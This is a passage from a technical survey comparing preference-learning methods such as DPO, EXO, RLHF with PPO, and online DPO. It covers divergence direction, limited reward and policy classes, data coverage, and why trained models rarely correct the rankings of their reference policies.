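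Ordinary pairwise DPO fails here too. Suppose the reference policy has q = 1/2, so that raters see British and American answers equally often. The DPO loss is convex in the log-odds of q and doesn't change when the two conventions are swapped, so its minimum is at q = 1/2. DPO therefore leaves the model where it started, however much raters dislike mixtures. This happens even when the comparisons are drawn from the reference policy, which helped in the three-answer example. RLHF moves away from q = 1/2 once the reward gap between consistent and mixed answers exceeds 2β, and the target above corresponds to a gap of about 3.2β.

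### EXO

Ji and colleagues' method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), keeps the two sets of weights and reverses the divergence between them:

```
EXO loss  =  Σ_i (policy weight i) · log( policy weight i / label weight i )
```

"Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment" proves that, for any policy class, the gradient of EXO's loss points in the same direction as RLHF's as K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, grows, provided that β is applied entirely to the reward. Training uses answers sampled from the reference policy, so the policy being trained doesn't have to generate any. If the data contain only labelled pairs, EXO gives the preferred answer a label weight of 0.999 and the other 0.001, because a weight of zero would make the loss infinite.

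In the first experiment, GPT-2 large continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier's log-odds served as the true reward. At the same divergence from the reference policy, EXO reached a higher reward than DPO or PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF). DPO did better with four scored answers per prompt than with labelled pairs, but got worse with eight. The drop at eight fits the theory, since more answers bring the loss closer to the target-to-policy divergence.

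Ji and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in dialogues. For each method, GPT-4 compared the model's outputs on 100 prompts with the reference policy's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset, judging each pair in both orders.

| Win rate (%) | DPO, pairs | EXO, pairs | PPO | DPO, reward model | EXO, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
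| Summaries, against reference policy | 57.0 | 83.0 | 77.0 | 70.0 | 88.5 |
| Summaries, against preferred answers | 30.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| Dialogue, against reference policy | 58.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Dialogue, against preferred answers | 37.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 | 60.0 |

They also trained ChatGLM2-6B to follow instructions, using 83,000 human-labelled pairs to fit the reward model. EXO beat its closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and by 5% according to human judges.

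With 100 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so most of EXO's leads over DPO are too large to be noise. Both methods used the same learning rate and the same two β factors. Ji and colleagues justified the β factors with a sweep on EXO, which may have favoured EXO somewhat.

It is less clear that the direction of the divergence produced the gains. The two-answer version of EXO does not choose a peak in the spelling example. Every comparison of a mixed answer with a British one has a counterpart with an American one, and changing q raises one predicted share by as much as it lowers the other. The labels' effects therefore cancel, and the rest of the loss is lowest at q = 1/2, the same compromise DPO reaches. Yet on real pairs, EXO beat DPO by 14 to 26 points.

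The two-answer version of EXO also changes the optimum. If a share p of raters prefers an answer and each label enters the loss separately, the loss is lowest when β times the margin equals 6.9·(2p − 1) for EXO, compared with log(p/(1−p)) for DPO. At p = 0.6, EXO's optimum corresponds to 80% of raters preferring the answer, although the true share is 60%. When a pair has only one label, the optimal margin is finite for EXO but infinite for DPO. Any of these differences could have affected the win rates. Han and colleagues built a family of losses that runs from DPO to EXO and got their best result close to EXO's end, but they also tuned it on labelled pairs, so the same doubt applies.

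The runs with a reward model are better evidence because they used four answers per prompt and graded labels. In these runs, EXO led DPO by 8 to 23 points. PPO also optimises the policy-to-target divergence, but on dialogue it did no better than DPO with a reward model, winning less often against the reference policy and slightly more often against the preferred answers. Ji and colleagues attribute PPO's weakness to noisy gradient estimates. If so, how well a method optimises the divergence can matter as much as the direction of the divergence.

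Ji and colleagues also varied the split of β on the dialogue task while keeping the product at 0.05. EXO matches the original RLHF objective only when β_π = 1, and that setting had the lowest GPT-4 win rates of the four they tried, 76.5% and 52.0%. The best setting, β_π = 0.5, reached 83.5% and 60.0%. With only 100 prompts, these gaps could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that matching RLHF more exactly helps.

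### What choosing one peak costs

The policy that concentrates on one spelling convention is better for a user who reads a single answer, but not for one who asks for ten different drafts. Ji and colleagues argue that diversity is worth having only if the additional answers are acceptable, and in the example the covering policy puts half its probability on answers that aren't. They add that the policy-to-target divergence also rewards entropy, which keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. This effect is weak in the example, where the American spelling keeps only 0.3% of the probability.

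But much of the loss of diversity can already be in the target policy. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward, the reference policy, and the kind and strength of the penalty together define the target. They find that when the penalty is weak, the target tends to be concentrated whichever direction of KL is used. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound for a penalty of the form KL(π_ref ‖ π). If the best strategy has a probability of 50% under the reference policy and its reward is 1 higher than every other strategy's, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives it a probability of at least 95%.

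Two equal peaks are therefore a special case. Suppose raters slightly favour British spelling, by a reward of 0.29. At β = 0.1, this makes the target (0.91, 0.04, 0.05). Minimising either divergence now favours the British peak, and the share of mixed answers is 13% for the target-to-policy solution and 5% for the other. The large contrast in the original example depended on the good answers having rewards that differ by much less than β.

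*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) reports that the usual KL penalty gives better alignment but less diverse output than the alternatives. Its experiments varied the penalty towards the reference policy, which changes the target, so they don't show what a restricted model loses when it approximates a fixed target. Lambert even argues that choosing one peak can preserve breadth, because reinforcement learning can move that peak towards high-reward answers and leave the model's older abilities intact. In this account, supervised training makes the model cover the whole target, which takes probability away from what it already knew. Lambert's comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, so it applies to DPO only to the extent that DPO behaves like minimising the target-to-policy divergence.

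### Are large language models restricted in this way?

Unlike the model in the spelling example, a language model can coordinate its two choices, because it writes the second word after the first. It can start with either convention with equal probability and then stick to it, so its policy class includes this particular target.

Ji and colleagues base their case on harder targets. They cite a proof by Lin and colleagues (2021) that models which write one token at a time can't represent every distribution of the form π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. The obstacle is easiest to see in the probability of the next token:

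```
π*(next token) = π_ref(next token) × (average of exp(r/β) over endings after that token)
                                    / (average of exp(r/β) over endings before choosing it)
```

A reward model only has to score finished answers, while the policy has to predict, at each token, how well all the possible endings would score. If the reward is for solving a hard puzzle, checking a solution may be easy, but predicting the score amounts to finding one. The policy therefore can't match some targets. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that preferences about summaries or dialogue define such targets, or that a model that misses one ends up between two peaks.

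In large models, the limits of training seem more likely to restrict which policies are reachable, as Hu and colleagues suggest. Even then, the direction of the divergence matters only if the best reachable policy is far from the target, because the two divergences are nearly equal for similar distributions. For two coins with probabilities of heads of 0.50 and 0.55, they differ by less than half a percent. A small β worsens the problem by moving the target further from the reference policy.

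Ji and colleagues sampled 256 answers from the reference policy for each of several movie-review prompts and estimated how much probability the trained DPO and EXO policies gave them. DPO gave too much to answers that the reference policy rarely writes, while EXO followed the target more closely where the reference policy puts most of its probability. This looks like covering, but the covering theorem doesn't apply because both policies learned from labelled pairs. A pairwise loss also does little to constrain the probability of answers outside the pairs, which could produce the same pattern in a model with ample capacity.

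If limited capacity is the cause, the gap between EXO and DPO should shrink as models grow, at least with many scored answers per prompt. Ji and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they trained each size on different tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap shrinks with model size.

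## When DPO loses to reinforcement learning, and when it wins

The examples so far gave RLHF the true reward. In practice, RLHF learns a reward model from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and that model can be limited too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all four combinations of adequate and limited reward models and policy classes. A reward model is adequate if it can represent the true reward, and a policy class is adequate if it contains the target policy.

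They judge both methods by the policy's value, which is the RLHF objective computed with the true reward. To isolate the effect of the limits, they assume unlimited labels, answers drawn from the reference policy, and perfect optimisation.

### One example, four outcomes

Their constructions use the same kind of limited model as the three-answer example, with probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). This time answers 1 and 2 are equally good and answer 3 is bad. The limited reward model has a matching defect: it must give answer 3 the average of the other two rewards. Take true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, a uniform reference policy, β = 1, and a θ that can range from −2 to 2. The reference policy then has a value of 8.00, and training leads to these values:

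| | Adequate reward model | Limited reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate policy class | RLHF 11.59, DPO 11.59 | RLHF 8.00, DPO 11.59 |
| Limited policy class | RLHF 9.93, DPO 8.00 | RLHF 8.00, DPO 8.00 |

When nothing is limited, both methods reach the target policy, which splits almost all its probability between the two good answers.

When only the policy class is limited, RLHF does better. It learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy in the class, which lies at one end of the range and gives the three answers probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12 (or the same with the two good answers swapped). DPO stays at the uniform policy. Raters split evenly between answers 1 and 2, and the comparisons with answer 3 pull θ equally hard in both directions, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0 for any reward gap and any β. The same symmetry kept DPO at the bad compromise in the spelling example.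 The symmetry does no harm until the reward gap exceeds about 3β, because up to that point the uniform policy is also RLHF's best choice.

RLHF's lead in the table depends heavily on the unlimited labels. At a reward gap of 12, only one rater in about 163,000 prefers the bad answer, so a reward model would need an enormous dataset to learn the size of the gap. At a gap of 4, one rater in 56 does, so the gap is much easier to measure, but RLHF's lead shrinks from 1.93 to 0.21.

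When only the reward model is limited, DPO still reaches the optimum because its policy can match every preference share. RLHF does not, because the preferences pull its reward model in conflicting directions, as they did θ, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. RLHF then gains no reward by moving away from the reference policy, so it returns that policy.

This combination can arise when a team saves money on the reward model. Shi and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a policy with 175 billion parameters was trained with a reward model of 6 billion. In principle, the team could avoid the disadvantage by using a second copy of the policy network as the reward model, because if the policy class contains the target, its log-ratios can express the true reward.

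For networks of the same size, a limited policy seems the more likely problem, given the obstacle in the previous section's next-token formula.

When the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, DPO and reinforcement learning give the same result. Both fit a reward from that set to the same comparisons, and DPO's policy is already the best one for the reward it fits. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved a related equivalence, but its version with a reference policy also requires the policy class to contain the unrestricted optimum. Shi and colleagues show that it is enough for the reward and policy classes to match.

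If both are limited in different ways, either method can win, though some of the proofs rely on very artificial cases. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which favours one of the two good answers, and RLHF wins by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF overshoot, and DPO wins by only about 0.000005. These cases rule out a general theorem in favour of either method but give little indication of how large the difference would be in practice.

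### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but replaces the fixed dataset with new response pairs that the current policy generates during training. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, raters label these pairs according to the true preferences.

This can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO. In one example, the policy class is still limited, the reward model has the same limits, and the true rewards are now 24, 12 and 0. Answer 1 is now the best, but the model can favour it only by wrongly ranking answer 2 below answer 3.

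| Method | θ | Probabilities of answers 1, 2, 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 12.0 |
| RLHF and ordinary DPO | 0.76 | 0.59, 0.13, 0.28 | 15.6 |
| Online DPO | 2 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | 20.3 |

In the fixed dataset, a third of the comparisons are between answers 2 and 3, and they keep θ from growing. Online DPO gradually stops generating this pair. At θ = 0.76, the policy generates it less than a quarter as often as the pair of answers 1 and 3, and at θ = 2 about 1/55 as often. The remaining errors involve answers the policy seldom writes. Uneven comparison counts, which pushed DPO towards the wrong answer in the three-answer example, push it towards the right one here.

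The comparison slightly favors online DPO, because it gets new labels from raters while RLHF uses a reward model fitted once, to answers from the reference policy. With matching policy and reward classes and the same data, the two methods give the same result, so online DPO's advantage comes from the new labels. RLHF could presumably benefit from new labels too, by refitting its reward model during training.

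Fresh labels also don't fix a limited policy class. With the original rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO ends at θ = 0, just as ordinary DPO does. If θ drifts above zero, the policy produces more comparisons of answers 1 and 3, which push θ higher. But raters still split evenly between answers 1 and 2, and those comparisons pull θ back more strongly. RLHF's gradient grows with the reward gap, but comparison labels stop changing once all raters prefer the same answer.

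Shi and colleagues proved this even for PILAF, a sampling method that draws more pairs with large gaps in implicit reward to offset the flattening of the logistic curve. When the policy already predicts the reward gaps fairly well, PILAF makes online DPO's objective approximate RLHF's, but the approximation gets worse as rewards grow.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset. Another GPT-2 model, trained to score harmlessness, supplied the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, but worse when only the reward model was limited. It also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

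The results match the theory, but the experimental design made some of this agreement likely. In the runs with an adequate reward model, RLHF used the true reward rather than having to learn one. In the runs with a limited reward model, online DPO still received feedback based on the true reward, so these runs compared accurate with inaccurate feedback as much as they compared the two algorithms.

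### When labels are scarce

With a finite number of labels, RLHF can have an advantage even if both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with answers of two tokens, a and b. Each token has d numerical features, and the part of the reward that depends on a uses only k of them. A reward model needs to learn only those k weights, while a DPO policy's probability for a must also reflect the likely quality of what follows:

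```
reward model's target for a  =  reward of a
DPO policy's target for a    =  reward of a
                                + β · log( average of exp(reward of b / β) over continuations )
```

In their construction, the extra term depends on all d features. The reward is sparse, but the function DPO has to learn is dense. For n labelled comparisons, they prove the following bounds on the mean squared error in the predicted reward gaps:

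```
DPO, with any estimator:                 at least of order  d / n
reward model, best fit with k features:  at most of order   k · log(d) / n
```

Suppose there are d = 1,000 features, k = 10 of which matter, and n = 10 million comparisons. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is at least 0.0001 and the reward model's is at most 0.000007, about 14 times smaller. The constants could change this ratio considerably, so only its scaling with d and k is reliable. The example uses so many comparisons because the lower bound on DPO's error holds only when n is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors.

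The result depends heavily on how the reward model exploits sparsity. The bound above assumes a search for the best set of k features, and with 10 out of 1,000 there are about 10^23 possible sets. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its guaranteed error is of order √(k·log(d)/n), or 0.0026 in the example. That is 26 times d/n, a rate that ordinary DPO training attains in this task. The practical method's guarantee is weaker than d/n whenever n is large enough for the lower bound on DPO to apply. The method may do better than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't establish that.

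Real rewards may also be less sparse than in the example. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. At 5%, the advantage in the example falls from a factor of 14 to about 3.

Their experiments give the theory some support. They trained GPT-2 reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and the reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer. They used no explicit sparsity method for the reward models, so if sparsity explains the result, ordinary training must have been enough to exploit it.

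### Earlier bounds

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared the methods for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Their bounds concern the shortfall in true reward, without subtracting the KL penalty, and add up several sources of error. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they are:

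| Source of error | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| n labels | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Stopping after t steps | (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β | (1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t |
| True reward outside the reward class by ε | ε | the smaller of ε and β·KL(best policy in the class ‖ target policy) |
| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | β·KL(reward-maximising policy ‖ reference policy) | the same |

If the reward and the policy have the same number of features d, the two label terms are equal at n = d/β². For β = 0.1, that is 100 labels per feature. With 1,000 features and 10,000 labels, the term is 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a term of 1.0 makes DPO's guarantee useless. With a million labels, the terms are 0.032 for RLHF and 0.010 for DPO, so DPO's is smaller.

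This advantage has a drawback, because the penalty term doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. RLHF can reduce the penalty by lowering β, but for DPO a lower β increases the error from limited labels. The best compromise sets β in proportion to √(d_P/n), which brings DPO's label error to √(d_P/n). The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. In the sparse example of Shi and colleagues, the methods perform differently even when the reward and the policy have the same number of features.

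The early-stopping term also favours RLHF. At β = 0.1, DPO needs about ten times as many steps as the reward model to reduce its error by the same factor. But these are upper bounds for particular algorithms, and the RLHF bound assumes exact average gradients in the policy stage. PPO has to estimate its gradients from sampled answers, so the bound leaves out much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning.

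If the true reward lies outside the reward class, RLHF keeps an error of order ε no matter how many labels it gets. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering β as the data grow. This agrees with the four-way comparison, where DPO won when only the reward model was limited. But DPO's term shrinks this way only if the divergence in it stays bounded, which isn't guaranteed because a lower β moves the target policy further from the reference policy.

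### Answers that nobody compared

The sparse-reward bounds measure errors on pairs in the dataset, but a policy can also move towards answers outside it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates this with three answers. The reference policy gives answer 3 zero probability, and the data contain only a preference for answer 1 over answer 2. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because answer 2 has zero probability and the loss doesn't involve answer 3. PPO would not produce this policy, because the KL penalty for giving answer 3 any probability is infinite. It puts all the probability on answer 1 instead.

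Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a general condition on coverage, meaning how well the dataset's answers represent those a trained policy might write. They draw the dataset's answers from the reference policy and measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, but online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage.

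This is because RLHF samples answers from its own policy during training, so it can measure and limit its KL divergence directly, while DPO evaluates probabilities only for the answers in its dataset. Song and colleagues' negative result also holds when rewards are bounded and raters sometimes disagree, so it doesn't depend on the one-sided labels in the example above.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain answer once in a million attempts. Global coverage applies to every policy, including one that always writes that answer, so its constant must be at least a million. Local coverage applies only to policies within a set KL divergence of the reference. If that limit is 1, a policy can write the answer at most about 9.5% of the time, or about 95,000 times as often as the reference does. That is still very large, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that local coverage is useful only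 if its constant is reasonably small.

Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), applies DPO's loss to the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from newly generated, unlabelled answers. HyPO beat DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on general chat benchmarks. However, Swamy and colleagues point out that such a penalty does not fully close the gap to online methods, so coverage can explain only part of the gap.

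### Why a reward model helps when it has the same data

Swamy and colleagues looked for the rest of the explanation in a setting where theory predicts no gap. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the reward model and the DPO policy from the same network and training both on the same human comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Online DPO therefore received no new human labels, unlike in Shi and colleagues' analysis. Online and offline DPO used the same loss, settings and number of gradient steps.

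With GPT-4o as judge, the online model's summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the dataset. The gap is puzzling at first because a reward model fitted to the same comparisons can't add information about what raters want.

One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If training tends to find simple functions, a reward model can learn a simple reward from relatively few labels. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

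Several results fit this account. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. A much smaller reward model was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the size of the policy. When Swamy and colleagues almost tripled the number of fresh pairs by adding prompts, the win rate barely changed, so the amount of training data doesn't seem to be the reason.

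They also tried to eliminate the gap by choosing tasks in which judging is no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To compute this score, a reward model would need the reference summary, and a model that had it could output it as its own summary. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

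Data coverage could also explain the two-word result. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, which should make the gap smaller under Song and colleagues' theory. The ROUGE-L result is harder to attribute to coverage, because those summaries were not shortened to two words.

In a further experiment, Swamy and colleagues built a dataset from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO from that policy only roughly matched ordinary DPO. If the simplicity of the reward fully explained the original gap, the reward model should have helped here too. Swamy and colleagues reply that online training in this case only relabels the same kind of summaries, and a further round, starting from the DPO-trained policy, did improve results. Even so, the first round's result suggests that where the summaries came from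 explains much of that gap. Label quality may also explain some of it, since GPT-4o both labelled this dataset and judged the final summaries.

### DPO against PPO

DPO outperformed PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments. But according to Shi and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO did better on safety and programming benchmarks after three changes to PPO: normalising the estimates of how much better each answer was than expected, using large batches, and updating the reference model slowly during training.

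Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward models. In the original experiments, PPO used a reward model they consider weak, based on GPT-2 large and trained for only three epochs. PPO did better in later studies with accurate rewards. That agrees with their theory, but the PPO recipe also changed between the studies, so the quality of the reward model is not the only possible explanation.

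Ji and colleagues' summarisation runs also suggest that the reward model matters a lot. Once DPO used the reward model's scores, it closed most of its gap with PPO in win rate against the reference policy, without any reinforcement learning.

A direct comparison of DPO and PPO can't show whether a difference in scores comes from capacity, fresh data or tuning. PPO has the capacity of two networks, since a reward model separate from the policy learns from the preference comparisons. It also trains on answers from its current policy, while DPO uses a fixed set. The algorithms have different settings, so a result can depend on which one the experimenters tuned more carefully. Swamy and colleagues tuned ordinary DPO extensively and got much higher scores than earlier work had reported, so some published gaps probably reflect poor tuning.

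Their own experiments used DPO's loss throughout, which largely removes the problem of tuning, but the online runs still had both a second network and fresh answers. An experiment could separate these two by having human raters label fresh answers from the current policy and training on them with DPO, without a reward model. If that closed the gap of 10 to 12 points, the second network would not be necessary.

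## Measuring how far trained models fall short of the DPO optimum

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how close several openly available models come to the optimum in the theorem, which a comparison of DPO with PPO can't show. They used the target-odds formula to calculate how often a perfectly trained model would rank a pair of answers correctly, and then checked how often real models do.

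### The score of a perfectly trained model

By the target-odds formula, the target policy ranks a pair correctly when

```
log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )  +  (1/β) · log( p/(1−p) )  >  0
```

The first term is the reference policy's log-odds, and the second is the correction that the optimum adds. The share of pairs that pass this test is the idealised ranking accuracy. Computing it requires no training but does require the true preference share p, which most datasets don't include. Chen and colleagues therefore used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of chat instructions for which four raters judged each pair of answers. They used the raters' split as p, replacing 1 with 0.999 where all four agreed to keep the correction finite.

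The test also depends on β, which is unknown for many models. Chen and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, and reported the minimum, median and maximum results. A smaller β enlarges the correction, which always favours the answer that most raters prefer. The maximum should therefore come from β = 0.01, the median from β = 1 and the minimum from β = 10.

| Model | Measured | Ideal (min., median, max.) | Measured, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised |
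|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90, 99, 100% | 54% | 86, 98, 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91, 99, 100% | 53% | 87, 97, 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67, 93, 100% | 54% | 73, 73, 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91, 99, 100% | 53% | 87, 97, 100% |

The models fall short of the median ideal by between 19 and 59 percentage points.

Answer length explains much of why accuracies can fall below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Length-normalised accuracy removes most of the effect of length by comparing the average probability per token (a geometric mean). But models generate answers according to their unnormalised probabilities, so unnormalised accuracy describes their behaviour better.

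Preference training barely changed the rankings. On the same data, Zephyr scored 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after, and Tulu 2 went from 41.9% to 42.1%. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model with no preference training, scored 40.2%, the same as Llama 2 Chat.

### Are the ideal scores too high?

The size of the correction casts doubt on some of the ideals.

| β | Correction when raters split 4–0 | Correction when raters split 3–1 |
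|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 691 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 11 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

At β = 10, the optimum can correct a ranking only if the reference policy makes the dispreferred answer at most twice as likely as the preferred one. Ranking accuracy could rise from about 42% to the reported 90% only if nearly half of all pairs were that close, and whole answers rarely are. On another dataset, Yang and colleagues found that the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47. If AlpacaFarm's log-odds followed a normal distribution with that spread, the ideal would be about 43% at β = 10 and at most 48% at β = 1. This is only a rough estimate, since AlpacaFarm's log-odds may be less spread out, but it suggests that the minimum and median ideals are much too high.

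The problem matters less for models trained with a small β. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.01 with Zephyr's official settings. If the Zephyr model in the table used the same value, even a 3–1 split gives a correction of 110, more than twice the spread. An ideal close to 100% is then plausible, and Zephyr's gap is still more than 50 points.

### Why wrong rankings are hard to correct

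Suppose the reference policy favours the dispreferred answer by c in log-probability. The margin measures how far training has shifted the log-odds from that starting point, so the trained policy's own log-odds are the margin minus c. The ranking becomes correct when the margin reaches c. Since the loss on the pair, −log σ(β · margin), falls as the margin grows, this gives Chen and colleagues' theorem:

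```
ranking correct   ⇔   margin ≥ c   ⇔   loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)
```

Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, however badly the reference policy ranks it. At β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| c | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Gradient weight at that point | Share of raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 88% |
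| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

The last column connects the threshold to the idealised score. At the optimum, the predicted share equals the true share p, so the loss on a label that agrees with the majority is −log p. This loss is low enough to correct the ranking only if p is at least σ(βc). With c = 20, even a perfectly trained model leaves the ranking wrong unless at least 88% of raters agree.

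Training may stop even earlier because a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows. DPO weights each pair by σ(−β · margin), which starts at 0.5. When a pair with c = 20 is about to change order, its weight has fallen to 0.12, and for c = 100 it is almost zero. The effect is small for mild errors, since a pair with c = 5 still has a weight of 0.38 at that point.

A smaller β raises the loss at which a pair changes order, but the policy still has to change just as much. At β = 0.01, a pair with c = 20 changes order at a loss of 0.60. That looks close to the starting loss, but the odds have to shift by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million.

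### How often training corrects a ranking

Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B themselves, with three random seeds each, on an Anthropic dialogue dataset. They tracked how each model ranked the two responses in 1,000 training pairs. This is a cleaner test than the table of downloaded models because they trained every model with DPO and took the pairs from its training data.

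In the Pythia 2.8B run reported in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to increase.

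The policy at that point is far from the exact minimum of the training loss. But with one label per pair, that minimum is degenerate, since it has infinite margins and fits even mistaken labels. The rankings therefore stay uncorrected partly because a single label gives little information about p, and a better optimiser alone would not add any.

### What the gap contains

The gap for the downloaded models has even more causes. Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat were trained with RLHF, and none of the four models is known to have been trained on the AlpacaFarm comparisons. Their accuracy depends on how well preferences learned elsewhere carry over to new prompts and raters, while the ideal assumes perfect knowledge of these raters.

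Limited data would cause errors even with a perfect optimiser. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial preferences, replacing the original rewards with evenly spaced ones that kept the answers in the same order. Accuracy rose considerably, especially with few samples, and improved most on the pairs whose original rewards had been closest. A moderate error in an estimated reward easily reverses the order of such pairs but seldom does so when the rewards are far apart.

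Some wrong rankings also aren't worth correcting. In one of Chen and colleagues' hardest examples, with c = 457.6, a user who has been asking about VPN services decides to check a review site. The preferred reply is about 150 words of further advice, and the dispreferred reply is "You're welcome." To rank this pair correctly, the model would have to assign a higher probability to that exact 150-word reply than to "You're welcome." A model could give long, helpful replies nearly every time and still fail this test, because its probability would be spread over a huge number of different replies.

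Chen and colleagues' statement that DPO directly optimises ranking accuracy is true only in a limited sense. The DPO loss rewards a policy for giving the preferred answer higher odds than the reference policy does, which is what the contextual preference accuracy of Wills and colleagues measures. An untrained policy scores 50% on this measure because unchanged odds get half credit. A policy that slightly raises the odds of every preferred answer scores 100%, even if it corrects no rankings.

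### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. To compare it with win rate, the usual measure, they had GPT-4 judge Pythia 2.8B's answers to 500 training prompts against the reference policy's answers. The two measures rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The test loss was still falling at that point, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the drop in win rate.

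In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference policy's log-ratio in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. This also multiplies c, so a low factor makes rankings easier to correct. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the factor was 1.25 or more, and also for models whose weights had stayed close to the starting point. At lower factors, once the weights had moved further, higher ranking accuracy came with a lower win rate. They suspect that enlarging the margin too much damages the writing ability the model acquired before preference training.

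These results prompted Liu and colleagues to test two opposite changes to the loss. They concluded that DPO wastes training on pairs it cannot correct, so they reduced the weight of pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 48.2% to 54.7% and that of Mistral 7B from 20.6% to 22.5%. When they instead gave the wrongly ranked pairs more weight, the model did worse than with DPO.

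In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue that DPO puts too much emphasis on correctly ranked pairs and too little on wrongly ranked ones. Their loss gives wrongly ranked pairs a larger target margin and correctly ranked pairs none, and they report both higher ranking accuracy and better answers. The two findings are less contradictory than they look because the papers measure ranking differently. Liu and colleagues use the implicit reward, which is relative to the reference policy, while Deng and colleagues use the model's own length-normalised probabilities, so a pair can be ranked correctly by one measure and wrongly by the other.

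### When the optimum itself prefers the wrong answer

The target policy itself misranks a pair when c exceeds the reward gap divided by β. Yang and colleagues found that this happened in 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, at β = 0.1. The average correction was 0.20, far smaller than the spread of 47 in the reference log-odds.

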